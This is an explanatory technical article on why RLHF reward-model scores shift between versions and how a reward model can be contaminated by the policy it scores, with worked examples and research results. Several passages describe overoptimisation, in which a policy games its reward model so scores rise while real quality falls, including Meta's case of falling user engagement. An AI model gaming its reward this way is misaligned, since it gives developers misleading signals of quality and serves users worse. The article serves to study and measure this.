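# Reward-model score drift between versions, and contamination of a reward model by the policy it scores

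## What does a reward model's score mean, and why are there successive versions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of their output. The language model being trained is called the policy. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The reward model is usually built from a language model too. Training adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher.

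Developers of production systems rarely use one reward model for a whole project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models all keep changing. Replacing a reward model raises two concerns. The new model may give the same response a very different score. And since teams often collect the new preference data on the policy's own responses, the new model can pick up quirks of the policy it will score. How serious either concern is depends on what a score means, and a score means less than its decimal places suggest.

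### The training pipeline

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, and annotators mark which response they prefer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers then train the reward model to predict the annotators' choices. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

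That last step can carry the policy a long way from the responses the annotators judged, so developers subtract a penalty for distance. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π₀ for the policy's starting point. Training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero while the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the starting model would seldom have produced. The number λ sets the price of moving.

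The coefficient on the KL penalty, λ, can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and detailed account of RLHF at the AI company Anthropic. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the policy's score, and they remarked that it might be wholly unnecessary. They also found that for much of training the gain in score grew roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. Including a KL penalty in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to its starting point.

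### What the comparisons fix, and what they leave open

The usual recipe for turning comparisons into scores goes back to a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

and training minimises, over all the comparisons in the data,

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response).

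Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The margin, or difference between the scores, is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is 0.31. Scores of 7 and 6, or −40 and −41, give the same probability and loss because the margin is still 1. If annotators choose A 73 times in 100, a margin of 1 is the best possible fit, and further comparisons between A and B can't show whether the scores should be near 1.5 or near 6.5.

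In general, adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves the margins between those responses unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The preference data therefore determine only the margins within a prompt, not the overall level of the scores or how scores on different prompts compare. In theory, the constant also doesn't change which policy maximises the KL-penalised objective. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ), and a factor shared by all responses to a prompt cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

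Bai and colleagues noted that the absolute value of a reward model's score has no meaning. To plot several reward models on one chart, they computed each model's mean score on several thousand held-out samples and subtracted it. This lines up the averages only on that set of samples, and they apologised that different plots in the paper may have used different sets. They could convert the difference between two scores directly into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A difference of one point is worth about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate.

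Comparing scores across prompts also causes practical problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to train on hard prompts, and a common shortcut is to pick those with the lowest average score. But longer conversations received systematically lower scores regardless of difficulty, and the shortcut over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. The team switched to picking prompts whose responses had widely spread scores. That spread depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, which the comparisons do constrain.

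Some reward models are trained in ways that fix the level of their scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes two of these methods. A model trained on right-or-wrong labels outputs an estimated probability that a response is correct, and a model trained on absolute ratings outputs a predicted rating. Some teams instead prompt a general language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade responses. Two judges may use the same ten-point scale differently, even though a mark out of ten looks like it has a fixed meaning.

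Even a margin can be trusted only within limits. A margin of 1 should mean that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested whether margins matched people's preferences in this way, using held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. The match was very good for the reward models they trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. During RLHF, the reward model has to score responses that differ from those in its training data, so these results may not hold.

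### Why teams retrain

As training proceeds, the policy produces responses unlike any in the comparisons used to train its reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers fit the reward model to responses from the initial policy, then apply it to a policy that moves further away with every update. The fitted parameters are therefore no longer a statistically consistent estimate for the responses the policy now produces. The paper proposes retraining the reward model after every few policy updates, giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output.

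Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Levine and others in which a reward model scored the better response higher 72.3% of the time on familiar material, but only 65.69% of the time after the experimenters replaced some words with random ones. Random words only roughly imitate the changes a policy makes in training, and probably understate their effect, because the policy shifts toward whatever the reward model scores highly, mistakes included. When that goes far enough, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is known as overoptimisation. Meta's team saw this in the twelfth version of its chat model. The team's reward model for user traffic scored the new version's responses above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9% in the live test.

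Bai and colleagues saw early signs of this in 2022. Their reward models were less accurate when both responses in a pair scored well. When they split the preference data to train a second, held-out reward model, the two models' scores diverged as the policy's scores rose. They attributed these problems to a shortage of comparisons between excellent responses, which the early models had rarely produced. To collect more, they used a method they called iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Because RLHF tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, they showed crowdworkers responses from several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

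Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those from the static data. That comparison was not clean, as the paper acknowledges, since the online run had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the team ran a second one. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from the same number in total, about 15,000 from each of three sources:

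- the original model;
- rejection sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several candidate responses (most often 16);
- the online RLHF policies.

With everything else equal, crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. This is decent evidence that fresh data helps for reasons other than quantity. It is weaker evidence that on-policy data (responses from the policy currently in training) helps, because only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies and the experiment cannot separate their contribution from that of rejection sampling.

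Retraining didn't make the scores accurate, either. Bai and colleagues took snapshots of the online policy during training, converted the reward model's scores into predicted Elo ratings, and compared those with ratings from crowdworkers who chatted with two snapshots side by side. The predictions were significantly too high. Part of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the last reply in a dialogue produced by other models during training, whereas the competing snapshots wrote every reply in the crowdworker test. When the team rescored the actual test conversations, a good share of the gap disappeared. Bai and colleagues suggest two further causes. One is that score margins may not add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, the formula implies that A beats C 98% of the time, but people are unlikely to agree that often. The other is that the reward model may have overrated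 the policy's responses. Using only the order of the responses instead of the size of the margins made little difference, so miscalibrated margins were not the main problem.

### What developers are known to do now

Researchers now commonly study the loop that Anthropic described. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines it as a series of rounds. In round t, developers train reward model r_t on the preference data, update the policy against r_t under a KL penalty, and then sample new pairs of responses from the updated policy for people to annotate.

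In the fullest recent account from a large developer, Nie and colleagues at Meta report 15 versions of the chat model between January 2024 and April 2025. They also report a series of reward models, each dated by its latest batch of data and trained on everything collected up to then. Their results show how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The version of 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch, where annotators had judged the last reply in an existing conversation, but on only 55.8% to 57.5% in the three later batches, from October, November and December. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting live, its agreement was 60.8% on its own batch and 50.0% to 51.3% on the later ones, which is about chance. The version of 29 December reached 74.2% on its own batch of existing conversations and did no worse than the September version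 on September's batch.

The users, the characters and the product's features also changed over the same months, so those figures don't isolate the policy as the cause. The team kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant, so new instructions to the annotators are a less likely explanation.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. He describes vendors delivering comparisons in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, with buyers hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. He also notes that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely to mean data from the current family of models, not necessarily from the latest weights.

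Liu and colleagues, by contrast, observe that most reward models are still trained once and then used as fixed scorers. Their survey covers published work on reasoning, so this needn't contradict the picture of constant updating in production. Some of the newest research updates the reward model so often that a version may last only a few steps. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) tests a method that updates the reward model on the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward-model update.

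### Version drift, distribution shift and contamination

When the policy and the reward model both keep changing, the average score can rise for more than one reason. Version drift is a change in the scores of fixed responses caused by replacing the reward model or judge. Distribution shift is a change in the responses while the reward model stays the same.

A made-up example shows how to separate the effect of new responses from the effect of a new scorer. An old reward model gives the old policy's responses an average score of 3.0. After retraining, the new reward model gives the new policy's responses an average of 4.2, while the old reward model gives those same responses an average of 3.4. Of the total rise of 1.2, 0.4 comes from the responses and 0.8 from the change of scorer. The 0.8 may just be a different arbitrary constant. The 0.4 could be improvement or overoptimisation against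 the old model, and these averages aren't enough to determine which.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which data connected with the policy changes a reward model, or the model's measured quality, for reasons other than how good the responses are. This can happen in three ways.

If a habit of the policy, such as heavy use of emoji, happens to be more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones in the reward model's training data, the reward model can learn to give the habit higher scores. Nie and colleagues checked for this by comparing length, formatting and emoji counts between chosen and rejected responses.

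The preference labels used to train a new reward model may come from the previous reward model, or from a model related to the policy, instead of from people. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, the base reward model labels part of the training data. One of the comparison methods in *The Flip Side of RLHF* trains the reward model on pairs of policy responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest for a prompt. If the old reward model overrated long answers, the new one will learn to overrate them too.

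The comparisons that a team uses to check a reward model may overlap with its training data, or may come from a policy that already fits the reward model's scoring too closely. In either case, its measured accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on new responses. Meta's team used completely separate conversations for training and offline evaluation.

Scoring responses does not contaminate a frozen reward model, because its weights do not change. A policy can find a response that earns an undeserved score and keep producing it, but this is overoptimisation and leaves the scoring function unchanged. The reward model itself becomes contaminated only if someone retrains it on affected data. A bad test can distort the team's estimate of the reward model without any retraining, but it does not change the model.

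On-policy data is the obvious fix for a reward model that has never had to rank the responses it now scores, and it is not contamination in itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that agreement with stored preference labels does not show that a reward model will be reliable on what a policy produces later. On-policy data can also cause problems. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, the policy did worse when the reward model learned only from comparisons between the new policy and the previous one than when older preference data was also used.

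## Why can a new version score the same response very differently?

A reward model prefers whichever of two responses to the same prompt it scores higher. A new version can change a response's score a lot without changing any preferences, which only breaks things that depend on the raw score, such as a cut-off or a chart of average scores. The score can also change because the new version ranks the responses differently, in which case training pushes the policy toward different responses.

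### The free constant for each prompt

Comparisons fix the margins within a prompt and leave the level open, so two versions can fit the same data equally well with different constants. Take two prompts with two responses each:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 2 | −1 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 1 | −2 |
| Prompt 2, response C | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 2, response D | −1 | 3 |

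Version 2's scores are 3 lower than version 1's on prompt 1 and 4 higher on prompt 2. Both versions score A above B and C above D by a margin of 1, so they make identical predictions about annotators' preferences. But version 1 ranks both answers to prompt 1 above both answers to prompt 2, and version 2 does the reverse. If a team keeps every response that scores above 1.5 for further training, it will keep only A under version 1 but C and D under version 2, even though version 1 scored D lowest.

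Subtracting each prompt's own average fixes this, because the scores on both prompts become 0.5 and −0.5 under both versions. Subtracting each version's overall average (0.5 and 1) doesn't, because A's score would still fall from 1.5 to −2.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into the free constant when they wanted to combine several reward models into one. Taking the lowest or the median of several scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant for the prompt. They added a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

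[r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²

which pulls the two scores in each training pair toward opposite sides of zero. In the example, it would pull both versions toward 0.5 and −0.5. This makes versions easier to compare, but it doesn't make prompts comparable. A prompt with two excellent answers and a prompt with two terrible ones would both end up centred on zero, because the comparisons never contained the information that would separate them.

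### Scale

If a new version doubles every score, the order of the responses stays the same, but the margins between them double too. When a margin grows from 1 to 2, the predicted share of annotators who prefer the higher-scoring response rises from 73% to 88%. A larger scale also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward during training.

When annotators disagree at a steady rate, their labels determine the scale, though not the constant. But if a pair has only one label, or if everyone agrees, a larger margin always lowers the loss, which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The final margins then depend on how long training runs and on whatever limits the scores.

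Wrong labels also limit the margins. If every careful annotator would agree on a set of pairs, but 20% of the recorded labels are wrong, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Cleaning the data to reduce the error rate to 10% raises the best margin to about 2.2, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Label smoothing, which trains the model as if a fixed share of labels were wrong, deliberately limits the margins in the same way.

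In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The scores rose during training, with noticeable jumps at the ends of passes through the data, but the gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. They call this reward inflation. It is mostly a change of level, since a change of scale would have widened the gap as well. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it doesn't favour a higher level, and the rise looks like a by-product of training. Two checkpoints from a single run can therefore give the same response different scores simply because one was trained for longer.

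The spread of scores can also grow. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for the place in the network where this happens. A typical reward model runs the prompt and response through a language model, takes the final internal vector (the hidden state) and computes its dot product with a learned weight vector. So the score equals

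(length of the weight vector) × (length of the hidden state) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Hong and colleagues found that the weight vector, which starts with a length of about 1, generally stayed near that length after training, so the margins had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew steadily during training. The variance of that distance also grew, with a long tail of pairs that ended up very far apart. The researchers argue that this dispersion is a main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar material.

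The paper's remedy adds another penalty to the loss, a multiple of the squared average of all the scores in a training batch. With this penalty, hidden-state lengths varied much less, and their range stayed about the same on new prompts and new responses. It is less clear why the penalty works, because the paper's derivation doesn't match its printed formula. In the derivation, the penalty pushes each score back in proportion to its own size, but the printed formula depends only on the batch average, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount.

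The batch penalty also doesn't fix the two-prompt problem. If we shift each version in the example so that its four scores average zero, the penalty is zero for both, but the two versions still give higher scores to different prompts' answers. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used applies to each pair separately, so it would address this problem.

Changing only the scale of a reward model's scores can't alter its preferences, but in practice the choices that change the scale also change what the model learns. Hong and colleagues compared a published 8-billion-parameter reward model with one they trained on the same data using their penalty. On RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle differences between responses, the overall accuracies were almost identical, at 70.1% and 70.0%, so a team that looked only at those figures would miss the differences on hard and easy comparisons.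 The penalised model scored 55.7% on the hard comparisons, against 47.8% for the published model, and 81.9% on the easy ones, against 88.4%. Hong and colleagues hadn't retrained the published model themselves, so other settings may have differed too.

### Equal accuracy, different preferences

Two reward models can be trained on the same data and perform equally well on the same test, yet score responses unlike those in the test differently. Eisenstein and colleagues measured these differences when only the random seed varied. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed controlled the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on preference data five times, using a different seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

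On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest model size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness dialogues (standard deviation 0.6 points).

Then the team had one reward model pick the best of several responses and had the other reward models score its pick. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run as the first model scored the pick a little lower than it did. Models from a different pretraining run scored it significantly lower, and making the models larger didn't close the gap. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

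The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. The team measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Matching test accuracy after retraining with a new seed is therefore weak evidence that the new version agrees with the old one on what the policy currently writes.

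These were small models by present standards, and changing the pretraining seed is a larger change than most teams make between versions. Wang and colleagues tested a much smaller change by training ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair of responses, they recorded the average and standard deviation of the ten margins. In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other claims to provide it. The ten models put the refusal ahead by 9.16 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so retraining can move the margin by a point without putting the preference in doubt. In another pair, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses ask almost the same follow-up question. The average margin was 0.0027 and the standard deviation 0.22, so which response scores higher is close to random and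 can change when the model is retrained.

This matters if many pairs are close, and during RLHF many probably are, because the policy's responses to a prompt tend to resemble one another.

Even leading reward models that score well on a benchmark can lose accuracy when its examples are reworded or reformatted. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the prompts and responses in RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons for testing reward models, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing text, introducing typos, adding spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in code. Accuracy fell substantially across the models, in some cases to below chance. In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one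 model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the models fixed, so they did not measure version drift directly, but their results show how models with the same benchmark score can differ on other inputs. Of the seven conventional reward models they tested (the kind that output a score directly), the best on the original benchmark was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes. A model that has learned to recognise good mathematics and one that has learned to recognise LaTeX boxes would get the same marks on the original questions, so a team could replace one with the other without noticing. Penalising the models during training for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently made them more robust, including to changes that were not in the training data.

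Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness without any rewriting. They measured how well their own reward models reproduced the rankings of a stronger one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On new prompts, a conventionally trained reward model reached 0.705 when the answers came from the same language models as in the training data, and 0.587 when they came from other language models.

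### A new base model

When a better pretrained language model comes out, teams tend to build their next reward model on it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching the base model can shift the reward model's preferences in a consistent direction, even when the preference data stays the same.

The researchers studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by several of the same researchers had compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, and found that the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

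To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists have sorted into agency (success, skills, freedom) and communion (love, friends, family). Over 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Over another 27 versions, about the worst thing ever or something similar, the order reversed, which is hard to explain by some words being more common. The free constant can't explain the difference either, because all these words are answers to the same prompt.

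The difference was already there in the base models, which assign different probabilities to the same words. Christian and colleagues made this precise by turning round the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If that formula says which policy a reward produces, it also says which reward would turn one model into another:

r(x, y) = c(x) + λ · log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this gives the reward on which Llama looks like an improved Gemma. The researchers weighted the result by how likely the two models are to produce each token, because otherwise junk tokens that neither would write dominate the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

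Preference training reduces the difference slowly. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the smaller Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Runs on a second dataset suggest that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With Alibaba's Qwen as the base, 100,000 were not enough. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though that group's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its biases too.

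One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models normally score, and a tilt toward "Freedom" may not matter much when the task is debugging code. The training experiments also used only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the tilt is systematic, so averaging over several models built on the same base would not remove it, although averaging should partly cancel differences between seeds.

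### New data, labellers or guidelines

A change in the preference data is the only cause on this list that a team may want. If annotators start following a guideline against flattery, the new version should score flattering responses lower, and if it scores them the same as before, it hasn't learned the guideline.

The same batch of labels can also bring unintended changes. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and of about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. At 63% agreement, having the other group label the same pairs would change more than a third of the labels. Some of those changes would be noise that would also appear if one group labelled the pairs twice. The rest would reflect a real difference in taste, which the new reward model would learn whether or not anyone intended it.

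Filtering and relabelling the training data also affect a reward model. Wang and colleagues sorted the Anthropic comparisons by the average margin of their ten reward models and trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest margins did worse than chance on the validation set. When the team flipped the labels in those tenths and retrained, the models improved, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. GPT-4's labels mostly supported this. On validation data sorted in the same way, they matched the original labels for only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest.

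Flipping labels is probably a safe way to repair plain errors. But the method finds labels that disagree with what ten similar models learned from the majority of the data. It would not distinguish an annotator who clicked the wrong button from one who correctly applied a new guideline in a dataset mostly labelled under the old one.

In experiments by Christian and colleagues, the number of comparisons greatly affected the gap between Llama and Gemma, while the choice between two unrelated preference datasets made little difference. They measured only one particular leaning, so the choice of dataset could still matter for how a reward model scores other things, such as refusals or length.

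### Implementation faults

Sometimes only the code around the reward model has changed. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* catalogues how this happens. The RewardBench software measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in a dataset. A user reported that the same model on the same data agreed 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% of the time, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three examples at once.

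The maintainers went looking for a bug and found several, mostly in the models and in the standard library that runs them:

- In one model family, processing examples in batches didn't work properly, and no warning appeared. Five identical copies of a text, scored together, got −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57.
- When the software shortened long inputs, it could cut off the final end-of-text token. The library reads the score at that token, so without it the score comes from the wrong place.
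- Many published reward models had an output layer with more than one number, left over from the library's default for sorting text into categories. Unless the model's own code handles this, it is unclear which number is the score.
- Arithmetic at limited numerical precision gives slightly different results with different batch sizes. Higher precision helped but didn't eliminate the differences.

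The chat template had the largest effect on the level of the scores. A template is the set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and each language model has its own. With the right template, one model gave the chosen responses an average score of 3.61 and the rejected ones 3.77. With the wrong template, the averages were 2.68 and 2.77, so every response had apparently lost about a point. Agreement with the labels barely changed, from 45.2% to 46.6%, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the error. Looking only at average scores, the team might have concluded that the reward model was much stricter.

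Numerical noise, by contrast, barely changes average scores but can change which response scores higher. After the maintainers' fixes, changing the batch size from 1 to 20 moved average scores by about a hundredth of a point but agreement by about one percentage point, because pairs with almost equal scores swapped order. Three models with average margins of 2.6, 0.8 and −0.2 all moved by about the same amount, which doesn't really support the Interconnects post's suggestion that reward models with wider margins should be less affected. The post estimates an unavoidable error of 1% to 3% on most results, which is as large as many of the improvements teams hope to see from a new version.

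Wu and colleagues found that some of their edits barely affected accuracy but drastically changed the raw scores. This makes small faults in text processing more worrying, because a new data pipeline that strips a line break or adds a space slightly changes responses that a team believes it has held fixed.

| Cause | Visible sign | Do preferences change? |
|---|---|---|
| Free constant | All scores for a prompt move by the same amount, and the amount differs between prompts | Not within a prompt; the order across prompts can reverse |
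| Scale | Margins grow or shrink by a similar factor | Not from scale alone; longer training or a new penalty can also change some preferences |
| New seed or data order | Test accuracy stays the same, but the versions disagree on close pairs and on the policy's recent responses | Yes, mainly on those responses |
| New base model | A consistent tilt toward certain kinds of answer, which persists across prompts | Yes |
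| New data, labellers or guidelines | Changes concentrate on the kinds of response that the new labels treat differently | Yes, and the team may have intended it |
| Implementation fault | The same weights give different scores when the template, batch size or precision changes | Noise flips close pairs; a wrong template may mainly shift the level; a wrong output or a missing end token can upset any preference |

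## How far have scores been seen to move between versions?

The direct measurements so far are of LLM judges. No published study appears to have scored a fixed set of responses with successive releases of a scalar reward model (the conventional kind, which outputs one unbounded number) and reported how the scores changed.

Skywork, which has released several generations of open reward models, comes close to reporting how far scores moved between versions. It trained version 0.2 after removing 4,957 comparisons that overlapped with RewardBench, but its model card compares the old and new versions only by RewardBench accuracy, which rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has results for 188 models on each of 1,824 test items, but these show whether a model ranked the best response first, not the scores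 it gave.

Skywork's model cards include one worked example, a word problem about sharing apples with a correct and an incorrect answer. The 8-billion-parameter model of version 0.2 scores the two answers 13.69 and −9.19. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model of the next generation, introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), scores 23.0 and 3.59 on the same problem. If the answers are the same on both cards, the incorrect one gained almost 13 points, and a team that discards everything below zero would now keep it. The margin shrank from 22.9 to 19.4, but under the Bradley–Terry formula both margins mean a practically certain preference for the correct answer. One example can't show how typical these changes are.

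### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out a simple model of what can change when a team replaces a judge. Judge version v gives an item x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and b_v is a constant. The function g_v turns the total into a mark, and a higher total always gets a higher mark.

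If only the constant b_v changes, all scores move by the same amount and the items stay in the same order. A team can correct this origin change by converting old scores into new ones.

Items can change order when the weights change relative to one another. Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight, and the new one gives soundness three quarters of the weight. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty scores 6 under the old judge and 7 under the new one. A proposal with 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty also scores 6 under the old judge but 5 under the new one, so no conversion from old scores to new ones can be right for both. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, unless the new weights are a multiple of the old ones, any conversion that preserves or fully reverses the old order will misrank some pairs, provided the items vary enough.

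In a resolution change, g_v becomes nearly flat over the range where the items lie, so the judge gives almost every item the same mark. Converting the old marks is pointless because the new ones no longer carry information. Milder stretching or squeezing of the scale keeps the items distinguishable and in order, so a conversion can undo it.

### Three replacements with frozen weights

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The number of parameters stayed the same between versions of Qwen and Mistral but grew from 27 to 31 billion for Gemma. The researchers themselves ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could change a model during the study, and they registered their main analyses before generating the scores.

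The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. Of these, 48 formed a reference set that included 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals. The other 300 formed the pool, and the pool results for Qwen and Gemma come from 220 of them. In the table, SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and Kendall's τ compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

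| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, reference set | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Average change, pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, interval includes zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Kendall's τ between versions, pool | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top-30% selection that changes | 37% | 39% | 59% |
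| Same share when one version scores the pool twice (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

These judges sample their answers, so rerunning the same version also changes the selection. Zhang and Yang estimate that changing the version adds 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral to the average of each pair's own reruns. This gives totals of about 38%, 52% and 34%, but only the Qwen total matches the main results. The selection figures for Gemma and Mistral evidently depend a lot on the details of the calculation, and the 59% for Mistral doesn't measure the effect of the new version alone.

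Qwen comes closest to a pure origin change. The shift was about the same on both sets, and the new version was better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones. Zhang and Yang point out that the best linear conversion of the old scores only reduced the standard deviation of the individual changes from 1.14 to 1.06. Much of that spread is probably noise, though, because the change they measured for a proposal in one pass correlated only weakly (0.25) with the change in a second pass.

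For Gemma the same correlation was 0.81, so the individual changes are real. The average change was small because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest. A stretched scale could produce some of this, but the order of the proposals must have changed too, because a linear conversion again removed little of the spread. The change also looks like an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

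Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. It was more lenient than 3.1 on average, but the average is not very informative when the scores mostly no longer distinguish between proposals. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones, which 3.1 had not done.

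The collapse depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the standard deviation of Mistral 3.2's scores on the reference set from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below version 3.1's 0.94. On 48 pieces of Python code, half with an inserted bug, version 3.2 was 0.79 SD more lenient than version 3.1 but used a normal range of scores. A team that tested version 3.2 only on code would have missed the collapse on proposals.

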